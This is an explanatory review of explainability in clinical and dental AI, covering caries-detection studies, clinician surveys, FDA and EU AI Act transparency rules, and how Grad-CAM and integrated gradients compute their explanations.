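# Explainability of clinical AI decisions: what dental and medical professionals need and what current methods deliver

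## What it means to explain a clinical AI output

Explainability in clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is how well a physician, dentist or patient can understand why an AI system produced a given output. Clinical AI systems flag lesions on images, estimate disease risk and recommend treatments. Many run on neural networks, whose calculations involve too many numbers for a person to follow, so developers often add an explanation to the output, meant to show why the model produced it. The explanation may be a heatmap over an X-ray, a list of weighted factors such as the SHAP method produces, or reasons that a language model writes in prose.

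Regulators treat explanation as one part of transparency. The US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the British regulator MHRA issued the guiding principles *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* in June 2024. In these principles, transparency covers a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic, meaning the basis for its result. Explainability is the degree to which a person can understand that logic. A clinician who doubts an output may need the performance figures more than the logic.

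### A disputed mark on a radiograph

Dentists use bitewing radiographs, which are X-rays of the crowns of the back teeth, to look for decay (caries) on the surfaces where neighbouring teeth touch. Suppose a dentist reads one of these surfaces as sound, and software then puts an arrow on it to mark early caries in the enamel, the outer layer of the tooth. The dentist must accept or reject the mark.

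*The ADEPT study* (Devlin, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested AssistDent, software of this kind, with 23 dentists and 24 radiographs. Twelve dentists saw the software's arrows and could delete them or add their own; the other eleven worked without arrows. Sensitivity, the share of real lesions that a reader finds, was 75.8% with the arrows and 44.3% without them. Specificity, the share of healthy surfaces that a reader leaves unmarked, was lower with the arrows, at 85.4% compared with 96.3%. Three of the study's four authors held posts at the company that makes AssistDent. *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues, 2026), a later study of another product, found the reverse among general dentists, who missed more lesions with the software but made fewer false marks.

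To judge how likely this arrow is to be right, the dentist needs the positive predictive value, the share of marks that point to a real lesion, which sensitivity and specificity alone do not give. It can be calculated for the dentists' final marks from the counts that Devlin and colleagues published. With the software, 591 of 1,013 marks (58%) matched a lesion that the expert panel had identified, compared with 317 of 415 (76%) without it. About one in five surfaces in those images had a lesion, a higher share than in the general population. If one in twenty had a lesion, about 21% of the assisted dentists' marks would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

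This figure differs a good deal between products. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues measured 97% for dentalXrai Pro working alone, while *Evaluating AI diagnostic accuracy in approximal dental caries detection on bitewing radiographs*, a 2026 test of the Diagnocat system, reports 64.7%. The two studies used different radiographs with different amounts of disease, so their results can't be used to rank the products. Still, a dentist would have reason to treat an arrow differently if the figure were 65% rather than 97%.

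The choice of treatment also depends on the depth of the supposed lesion. The expert panel in the study by Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues chose monitoring for 87 of 96 enamel lesions, and a restoration (a filling, for instance) for 35 of 52 lesions that had reached the outer dentine beneath. The study's software marked regions but did not give a stage. The radiographs also gave no information about the patient's caries risk, symptoms or clinical findings, which a dentist would normally weigh alongside the image.

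All of that is information about performance, the finding and the patient. Only the question of why the software placed the arrow there calls for an explanation of the model. The software may have responded to a faint dark area in the enamel, or to something else, such as the overlap of two neighbouring teeth on the image, which can make early lesions hard to read.

### Models and kinds of explanation

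A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a condition now (diagnosis) or will develop one later (prognosis). *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* (2021) defines such a model as any combination or equation of two or more predictors that yields this estimate for an individual. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for fractures among its examples. The caries software is also a clinical prediction model in a broad sense, with the radiograph as its input.

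Some models are simple enough for a clinician to read the calculation directly. A score that gives two points for age over 65 and three for smoking is an interpretable model because the sum itself explains the result. Collins and colleagues note that more flexible machine learning methods typically produce no simple equation, and that even the predictors they use are sometimes unclear. Developers of such models usually use a post hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes after the model has made its prediction. Unlike the points in a score, this explanation can misrepresent how the model reached its prediction.

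Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns the output for one patient, such as an arrow on a particular tooth. A global explanation concerns how the model behaves across all patients, such as which predictors carry the most weight. Dental research has concentrated on explanations that are both local and post hoc. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies and classified 49 as offering only local explanations and 46 as using only post hoc methods.

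The arrow is a detection mark that shows where the software reports a finding, but not why. Papers differ on whether such marks count as explanations, and this affects which studies count as evidence. Thaweesapphithak, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry*, count boxes and highlights as "proxy explainability", though they acknowledge that these cues do not reveal the model's reasoning. They therefore include the AssistDent trial among their 19 studies of explainable AI. Al-Hammad and colleagues do not include it among their 61. The trial compared arrows with no arrows, so it measured how AI output affects dentists and cannot show what an explanation would add.

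### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is plausible if it looks right to the reader, and faithful if it reflects what the model actually used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, illustrate the difference with a program that learns to write explanations by imitating human-written ones. Its explanations will tend to convince readers, but nothing in its training requires them to match the calculation behind the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when explanations have legal consequences.

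The same can happen on the bitewing. A heatmap that highlights the contact between two teeth will look sensible to a dentist, because early caries occurs there. The teeth also overlap there on the image, so the model may have detected demineralised enamel or reacted to the overlap, and even a faithful heatmap would not show which.

Researchers can measure plausibility by asking users, but *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats it as a property that varies with the user's knowledge and biases. Faithfulness is harder to establish, and a dentist's approval of a heatmap does not establish it. Nobody can observe a complex model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary between tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*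 (2026) describes the validation of faithfulness as an open problem.

### Four purposes

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) draws on social science to list several reasons people explain things to one another, including to verify that the explainer understands the matter, to assign blame, and to justify or persuade. Explanations of clinical AI have at least four uses, and an explanation that works for one does not necessarily work for the others.

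One use of an explanation is to check a single decision. In the bitewing case, the dentist has a patient in the chair and wants to know whether to believe the arrow. The explanation can help only if it looks different when the arrow is wrong and the dentist can see that difference in the time available. A heatmap that covers the contact area on every flagged tooth does not help the dentist tell correct arrows from incorrect ones, even if it describes the model accurately.

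Developers, auditors and hospitals considering a purchase need to find faults in a model. They can examine thousands of outputs and use both global and local explanations. They often look for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no clinical relevance to the disease. Al-Hammad and colleagues mention irrelevant anatomy, imaging artefacts and acquisition markers. For this purpose, an implausible explanation can be the most valuable kind if it is faithful, because a heatmap centred on a marker in the corner of the radiograph shows the developer what to fix. A method tuned to please clinicians could hide such a fault.

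Informing the patient requires much less information about the model. The patient needs to know what the finding is, how sure the dentist is of it, what part the software played and what the options are. Devlin and colleagues suggest that patients may understand arrows on a radiograph more easily than the pie chart in Cariogram, a tool for estimating caries risk, though their study did not test this. A plain detection mark may be enough for this conversation, even though it does not show how the software works.

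Finally, someone may later have to account for the decision to a patient who complains, an insurer or a court. That requires a record of what the software displayed at the time, which version was running, and what the clinician decided and why. An explanation generated months later from an updated model may not match the one the clinician acted on. The European Commission's *Article 86* page summarises the right to an explanation of certain decisions that the EU's AI Act gives affected people, but this right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act.

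### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is an attitude towards a system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, meaning how far the system's output changes the decision. The two can differ, since a clinician may have to use a tool they distrust or never need one they trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately, which means following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. It concludes that trust scores do not show whether reliance is appropriate. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so the review provides little evidence about clinicians.

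When the software marks a surface that the dentist has read as sound, four outcomes are possible. The names in the table come from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025).

| | The surface has a lesion | The surface is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Dentist accepts the mark | Correct AI reliance | Over-reliance |
| Dentist keeps the first reading | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

If the dentist and the software agree from the start, nobody can tell from the final decision whether the dentist relied on the software. To fill in a table like this one, an experiment therefore has to record the dentist's own reading before showing the software's output.

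Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* reproduces the definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who distinguish two errors people make when they let automated cues replace their own search for information. A dentist makes a commission error by accepting a false arrow, and an omission error by overlooking a lesion because no arrow appeared. Explanations attached to arrows cannot prevent omission errors. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the AI Act, providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that lets human overseers stay aware of automation bias and disregard or override an output. Written rationales may worsen the bias because fluent prose can convey more confidence than the output deserves, but *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical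 reasoning, found no study that had tested this directly.

### The net effect of an explanation

An explanation can improve decisions when the AI is right and worsen them when it is wrong. To find the balance, take two groups of clinicians who see the same AI outputs, one with explanations and one without. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *g* the gain in correct decisions on those cases, in percentage points, and *l* the loss on the cases where the AI is wrong. Then

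net effect = *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

Suppose an explanation adds 5 points when the AI's advice is right and subtracts 15 when it is wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the net effect is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 15 = +1 point. If it is right 70% of the time, the net effect is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 15 = −1 point, so the same explanation becomes harmful. The net effect is zero when the AI's accuracy *p* equals *l* / (*g* + *l*), where *g* is the gain from the explanation when the advice is right and *l* is the loss when it is wrong. In this example, that accuracy is 75%.

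The loss from an explanation could plausibly be three times the gain. Suppose that, without explanations, skilled clinicians already decide correctly in 90% of the cases where the AI is right and, by overruling it, in 70% of the cases where it is wrong. An explanation that makes them more likely to agree with the AI can raise the first rate by at most 10 percentage points, but it can lower the second by up to 70.

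Real decision support shows the same asymmetry, though the comparison is between alerts and no alerts. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reported an experiment in which correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6%. If the error rate without support was the same in both kinds of case, the support would have had to be right about 60% of the time to avoid increasing errors overall.

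The value of *p* has to come from the cases in question. Diagnocat agreed with the experts on 91.6% of surfaces, mostly because most surfaces were sound and it left them unmarked, but only 64.7% of its marks were right. With the invented gain of 5 and loss of 15, an explanation would yield about +3.3 points at 91.6% and −2.1 at 64.7%. The lower figure applies to a dentist looking at an arrow. The formula also weights all errors equally, although a false mark that leads to drilling should count for more than one that does not. Devlin and colleagues consider the risk from a false enamel mark minimal as long as dentists follow guidelines and do not restore the tooth.

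This calculation does not include trust. A clinician who trusts the AI more will probably follow more of its good advice and more of its bad advice, which increases both *g* and *l*. How often people follow the AI does not determine their accuracy either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in 66.7% of cases and people who follow it in 66.7% of cases. Their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3%, if they override only correct advice, to 100%, if they override only wrong advice. Confidence is no better a guide. In the bitewing study by Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues, readers were more confident when they had the software's marks, whether they staged a surface correctly or not. Higher trust after an explanation is therefore not evidence of benefit unless someone has also counted the decisions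 that improved and the ones that got worse.

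## What physicians, dentists and regulators ask for

Nearly all clinicians who answer surveys about AI want explanations with its output. Fewer rank explanation first when they have to choose, and much of what they call explanation is information about the finding or about how well the software performs. Rules in the United States and the European Union similarly emphasize such information, and neither set requires a heatmap or a list of weighted factors for software that reads medical images.

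### Dentists

Mihut, Pantea and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, surveyed 287 people in Romania between April 2025 and April 2026. About half (52.6%) were dental professionals. The others were lawyers, forensic physicians, healthcare administrators and patient representatives. Respondents rated from 1 to 10 how important it is that AI explains its decisions clearly, and 242 (84.3%) chose 8 or higher. On a separate question, 87.8% said they would not trust an AI recommendation if they could not verify its reasoning.

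The article's main text does not give separate percentages for dental professionals on these two questions, but the totals set a minimum. At least 106 of the 151 dental professionals (70%) scored explanations at 8 or above, because only 45 respondents in the whole survey did not. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 77% for the question on trust. The four groups did not differ significantly on either question.

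Respondents endorsed almost every safeguard in the questionnaire and never had to choose between them, so these percentages don't show a special demand for explanation. Support was 91.3% for testing on diverse patient populations, 90.8% for legal audits of algorithms, 89.2% for international certification standards and 89.1% for standard clinical protocols. Many respondents also knew little about the technology. Only 56.1% reported basic knowledge of AI principles, and 44.6% gave themselves the lowest possible score for familiarity with AI testing standards. The wording of the trust question is ambiguous too, since a dentist may feel able to verify an arrow on a bitewing by rechecking the radiograph and examining the tooth, without any explanation of how the model works.

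In *Stakeholder-Reported Requirements for Future Artificial Intelligence Decision Support in Periodontal Care*, Ayash, Ismailova and colleagues (2026) asked 33 dentists in Kazakhstan, mostly private practitioners in Astana, to pick the single most important aspect of transparency in a future AI system for gum disease. Twelve (36.4%) picked access to the source data, ten (30.3%) a clear division of responsibility between clinician and AI, and seven (21.2%) an explanation of the reasoning. Two picked the system's operational limitations and two the labelling of synthetic results. With so few dentists, the order is uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the share choosing explanation runs from 10.7% to 37.8%. The difference from the Romanian result must come partly from the question format, since a respondent can give ten safeguards the top score but can pick only one as the most important.

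Half of the 18 dentists with more than five years of experience picked responsibility, compared with one of the 15 less experienced dentists, most of whom wanted the source data. Ayash and colleagues made 71 comparisons by experience, and none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so this difference is at most a hypothesis. In the same survey, 20 of the 33 dentists named the lack of a legal framework and liability insurance as a barrier to using AI, more than named any other barrier. In Romania, 74.0% of respondents would not use AI if legal liability remained unclear.

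For *Barriers and Enablers for Artificial Intelligence in Dental Diagnostics*, Müller, Mertens and colleagues (2021) interviewed eight German dentists and five patients by telephone in 2020, when the first AI tools for dental diagnostics were entering the market. A main barrier was the fear that the software would make errors that dentists could not detect. One dentist doubted that a program could tell overlapping structures from caries, which is the difficulty with the disputed bitewing described earlier. Another feared that it would report something that was not there. A third expected colleagues to look only at the areas the software marked.

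One of these dentists wanted time to look again and decide whether a mark was a real finding or a software error. A patient made the plainest request for an explanation, suggesting that the program could write "Because of this thing I marked it that way". Müller and colleagues take their interviews as support for explainable AI, though an explanation would not address every fear they recorded, such as the fear of overlooking unmarked lesions. The distrust has lasted, since 17 of the 33 Kazakh dentists in 2026 named distrust of automated diagnostic output as a barrier.

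### Physicians and other hospital staff

Early work on physicians' needs dealt mainly with risk predictions. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians from intensive care and emergency medicine. The clinicians valued scores that show how much each patient characteristic contributed to a prediction, because these drew their attention to the relevant facts. They considered accuracy alone insufficient and also wanted a measure of each prediction's certainty. They found explanations by example, which show earlier patients with similar data, less useful. Such examples depend on how the software defines similarity, and patients with similar data can have very different outcomes.

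More recent interviews suggest that the need for an explanation depends on the situation. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of HIV care, one clinician would open the explanation if the AI rated a patient as high risk but the clinician judged the risk moderate or low, and saw little reason to open it if the two agreed. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), six of the nurses and doctors interviewed linked the need to how complex the patient's condition and the decision were. One nurse thought an alert about which bed to give a patient needed less explanation than one about whether a patient had pneumonia or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

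Two participants in the same study mentioned the clinician's level of experience, and one of them, a senior nurse, thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. Yet junior staff may be the most likely to follow bad advice. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (2026), a scoping review of healthcare professionals' views, includes four studies in which participants feared over-reliance and a loss of critical thinking, and it quotes a clinician who expected novices to follow recommendations automatically. The review also found two studies in which participants wanted to understand the output but not the model itself. A resident physician in one of them did not "need to know how the algorithm works".

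Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez (2026), in *Towards HCXAI*, interviewed six healthcare professionals and collected 41 questionnaires. Participants ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in trust, but still consistently asked for explanations. They trusted AI more for administrative tasks than for clinical decisions, regardless of their experience with it. Gondocs and Dorfler (2024), in *AI in medical diagnosis*, interviewed 17 dermatologists and identified four themes: explainability, responsibility, ways of interacting with AI, and the mindset needed to work with it.

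In most of this research, participants discussed explanations in general terms. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) instead showed 33 participants examples of explanations for AI diagnoses of chest X-rays. The paper describes the participants as physicians, although 15% were medical students. Most (88%) agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis, and 64% agreed strongly. They rated eight forms of explanation, and a diagnosis without an explanation, from 1 to 5 on four aspects. The table gives the average ratings for the single forms and the highest-rated combination.

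| | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box and written report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |
| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Chatbot | 3.67 | 2.76 | 2.73 | 2.76 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |

The heatmap scored lower than giving no explanation on every aspect except completeness. It is the only form in the table designed to show which parts of the image influenced the model. The box only marks a detection, and the reports described the X-ray as a radiologist would. Wagner and Schlippe suggest that the report may have scored highest on completeness because radiology reports are familiar. The ratings are therefore better evidence of how physicians would like to receive a finding than of how they would like to learn the model's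 reasons for it. They also come from a small group, 63% of whom disagreed that they had experience with AI-based diagnosis.

Patients may want different explanations from physicians. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 news report on Bioengineer.org, describes a clinical scenario study that compared physicians with patient proxies, people who answered in the role of patients. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the proxies reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to be different for the output to change. For example, such an explanation might state that the estimated risk would fall below the treatment threshold if the patient stopped smoking. If the result holds, a hospital could not simply show patients the explanation it chose for physicians.

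### The needs that recur

Several requests recur in these studies, although the participants worked in different specialties and with different kinds of AI. The middle column of the table shows how software could meet each one for the disputed bitewing.

| Need | On the disputed bitewing | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the patient's own data | The dark area in the enamel that led to the mark | Clinicians interviewed by Tonekaboni and colleagues; possibly the 12 dentists in Ayash and colleagues who picked source data |
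| Certainty of this output | The probability that this surface has a lesion | Clinicians interviewed by Tonekaboni and colleagues |
| Known failure cases | A warning that overlapping teeth cause false marks | Dentists in Müller and colleagues, who feared such errors |
| Validation on similar patients | Error rates in patients of the same age and caries risk | 91.3% of respondents in Mihut and colleagues; participants in Cadena-Yanez and colleagues, who ranked validation and bias above explainability |
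| Reasons when clinician and AI disagree | Features that count for and against a lesion | The HIV clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* |
| Clear responsibility | A record of the mark and of the dentist's decision | Ten of 33 dentists in Ayash and colleagues |
| Something to give the patient | A short report in plain language | Four of five patients in Müller and colleagues |

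Only two of these needs, the evidence behind the output and the reasons for a disagreement, require an explanation of the model. A manufacturer could meet the others with test results, a calibrated probability (one that matches how often such marks turn out to be correct), good records and a well-written report. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) reaches a similar list by argument rather than by survey. It recommends that an explanation identify the supporting evidence, state the uncertainty and relevant limitations, and clarify how the result bears on the immediate decision. According to the review, needs are also likely to vary by role. An endoscopist may need to know where the lesion is and which features suggest another diagnosis, while a pathologist may need to trace the output to visible features of the tissue.

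Dentists and physicians are difficult to compare directly. Ayash and colleagues also surveyed 91 physicians, but asked only the dentists about transparency. In the interviews, dentists talked mostly about false marks on images they also read themselves, relying too much on the software and how patients would react to it. Müller and colleagues point out that dentists compare radiographic findings with clinical signs and then carry out the treatment themselves. A dentist can therefore often check whether a mark is correct by examining or treating the tooth.

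Much of the hospital research concerns alerts and risk scores. When a score combines many measurements, physicians have no image to look at, so they have more need to know the factors behind it. Seven participants in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* also hoped that explanations would relieve cognitive overload and prompt safety checks, which the German dentists did not mention. Some of this difference is probably due to the contrast between images and scores rather than between the two professions. When physicians judged AI output on chest X-rays, they too preferred a box and a description of the finding.

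### Limits of stated preferences

Surveys and interviews can show what clinicians expect from an explanation, but not whether it would improve their decisions. They do not measure the gain from an explanation when the AI is right or the loss when the AI is wrong, which the formula given earlier requires. Mihut and colleagues acknowledge that their questionnaire dealt mostly with hypothetical attitudes to AI in general, and that its results are not evidence of how people behave when they make decisions with a particular system. Wagner and Schlippe also studied decisions, and half of their participants trusted false AI diagnoses, although nearly all of them had called explanations important.

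The samples are also a problem. Both dental surveys recruited through professional networks and institutions without random sampling, and their response rates can't be calculated. Dentists interested in AI or its regulation may have been more likely to answer. The German interviews covered eight dentists, which is enough to identify a concern but too few to estimate how common it is.

Clinicians may also prefer explanations for reasons unrelated to their faithfulness. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior neonatal doctor favoured one method because "it fits with my ground truth", and seven participants wanted explanations that fit their own mental model. Preferring plausible explanations can favour methods that hide a model's faults. But four participants valued plausible explanations that could challenge their view as well as confirm it.

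The HIV clinician saves time by opening an explanation only after disagreeing with the AI, but this means that explanations can't help prevent mistakes that the clinician and the AI both make. Interviews can reveal such habits, which an experiment that forces every participant to read every explanation would miss.

### The FDA's condition of independent review

In the United States, the information that comes with a recommendation can help determine whether software counts as a medical device at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

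1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

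The FDA interprets these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. To help professionals review recommendations independently, the guidance recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended use, users and patients, the required input data and, in plain language, the logic or methods behind the recommendations. It should also describe the development data and clinical validation results, so that professionals can judge whether these apply to their patient. The software should also flag missing or unexpected values in the patient's data. Much of this matches what clinicians ask for in surveys, including validation on similar patients. The guidance does not prescribe a particular explanation method, such as heatmaps or SHAP values.

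In the FDA's view, software that supports a time-critical decision does not meet the review condition, because the professional has too little time to examine the basis of the recommendation before acting. In the 2022 version, the FDA expected software to offer a list of options rather than a single recommendation. Under the 2026 revision, it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

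Caries software cannot use this exemption, however well it explains the marks it places on a radiograph. Software must meet all four of the statute's conditions, and one of them excludes image analysis. That condition also excludes software that analyses chest X-rays, CT scans or digital images of tissue. A model that calculates risk from the age, diagnoses and laboratory results in a patient's record can still qualify if a physician can review the basis for its result.

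Image software must therefore follow the device rules. The FDA regulates software that marks suspected caries as a "medical image analyzer". Manufacturers must test whether such software improves readers' performance in the intended population. The labelling must describe the intended patients and reading procedure, the situations in which the device may fail, and the test results. The rule thus covers the known failure cases that dentists worry about, but it does not require the software to show why it marked a particular tooth.

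### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies its main transparency and oversight duties to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent conformity assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. Most diagnostic AI qualifies this way, because one of those laws, the Medical Device Regulation, generally requires an independent assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A system can also be high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

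Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer, meaning the hospital or practice that uses it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the intended purpose, the level of accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must also give the performance for specific groups of people. They must describe the system's capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider could argue that a caries detector with documented accuracy, clear limits and no heatmap satisfies the article.

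Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Besides the provisions on automation bias and overriding described earlier, it requires that overseers be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and interpret its output correctly. For interpreting output, it refers to the available tools and methods, which could include post hoc explanations, but it sets no standard for their faithfulness.

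Article 86, unlike Articles 13 and 14, gives patients a right to an explanation, but it does not apply to most medical devices. It entitles a person to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right is limited to Annex III systems, and a medical device is normally high-risk through Annex I, so a patient whose dentist drilled into a sound tooth after seeing an arrow could not rely on it. Patients could invoke Article 86 for the healthcare uses that Annex III does list, including emergency patient triage and systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for healthcare services.

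The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved in certain automated decisions, mainly those made without human involvement. A decision that a dentist makes after examining the tooth would usually fall outside this right. The boundary is less clear for a risk score that clinicians follow almost automatically, because the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2023 credit-scoring case (*SCHUFA*) that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifies what a meaningful explanation must contain in clinical practice.

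The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, 2026), they will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. The date for medical devices is a year later than the original Act provided. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a dental practice could continue to use older software that Articles 13 and 14 never covered.

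## How the main explanation methods work

American and European rules do not prescribe an explanation method, so developers choose one. Every available method answers a narrower question than "Why did the software mark this tooth?" For example, a heatmap shows which part of the radiograph raised the model's score, and a list of weighted factors shows how much each piece of patient data contributed to a risk estimate. A clinician who knows roughly how a method works can tell which question it answers.

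### Grad-CAM

Many AI systems for medical images use convolutional neural networks. These networks pass the image through a series of layers, and each convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps. A feature map is a grid in which a high value means a certain pattern occurs there. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers to more complex ones such as parts of objects. The network then combines the last feature maps into a score for each possible answer, such as "caries".

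Grad-CAM turns these last feature maps into a heatmap. As Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues describe in *Grad-CAM* (2016), the calculation runs as follows:

1. Choose the answer to explain and compute its score, *y*, for the image.
2. For each cell of each feature map, compute the gradient of the score, which is how fast *y* would change if the value in that cell changed slightly. Average the gradients over the whole map to get that map's weight.
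3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together, cell by cell.
4. Replace negative totals with zero, enlarge the grid to the size of the image and display it in colour.

If *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the value of map *k* in cell (*i*, *j*), and *Z* is the number of cells in a map, then

weight of map *k*: αₖ = (1/*Z*) × Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

heatmap in cell (*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

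Suppose a caries network has only two final feature maps. One responds to dark spots in enamel and has a weight of 0.5. The other responds to overlapping tooth edges and has a weight of −1, because overlap lowers the caries score. In a cell where the maps have the values 4 and 1, the total is 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1, so Grad-CAM colours the cell. Where the values are 4 and 3, the total is −1, and the cell stays blank. A cell with neither pattern is also blank, so the dentist can't see that overlap counted against caries in this one. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because these probably belong to other objects in the picture, and their heatmaps located objects less accurately without this step. In a diagnosis, however, evidence against a disease can matter as much as evidence for it.

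The heatmap cannot be finer than the feature maps. Selvaraju and colleagues report maps of 14 by 14 cells for the VGG network. Other common networks, such as ResNet-50, reduce an image of 224 by 224 pixels to 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. On a whole bitewing about 40 mm wide, each cell is nearly 6 mm across, most of the width of a premolar. The enamel where two teeth touch is only a millimetre or two thick, so a small enamel lesion fills a fraction of one cell. Enlarging the grid blends neighbouring cells into smooth contours, which makes the heatmap look more precise than it is. A developer can improve the resolution by giving the network a crop of a single tooth. If the crop is 10 mm wide, each cell covers about 1.4 mm.

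Grad-CAM works without changing or retraining the network, unlike its predecessor CAM, which worked only with one kind of architecture. Computing a heatmap takes one forward pass through the network and a partial backward pass. The heatmap is specific to the chosen answer, so in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmap for "cat" covers only the cat.

That specificity has limits. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heatmaps of the same husky photograph, made with a different method. One marks the evidence for a husky and the other the evidence for a flute, but they look essentially the same. Heatmaps for a cat and a dog can differ because the animals occupy different places, but heatmaps for two diagnoses of the same spot on a radiograph may not differ.

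### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients give every pixel its own score, so they avoid the coarse grid of Grad-CAM. A simpler method, computing the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, can give no credit to an input that matters, as *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows. In its example, a model has one input, *x*, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If *x* is 2, a slight change in *x* has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and *x* gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if *x* were 0.

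Their solution is to start from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, and to change it gradually into the real input. For photographs the usual baseline is a black image. The procedure computes the gradient at each step along the way, averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the total change in that pixel:

attribution of pixel *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × average of ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ along the path

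Here *x*ᵢ is the pixel's value, *b*ᵢ is its value in the baseline and *F* is the model's output. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the input now gets credit for the whole output.

The attributions always add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, so developers can use the sum to check the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, and advise adding steps if it is further off.

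"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also applies integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina. The attributions fell on a few small spots that looked like lesions. Pixels at the edges of the lesions had positive values and those inside had negative values, which suggested that the network relied on the boundary. Grad-CAM could not have shown this difference between edge and interior, because its cells are too large and it drops negative values.

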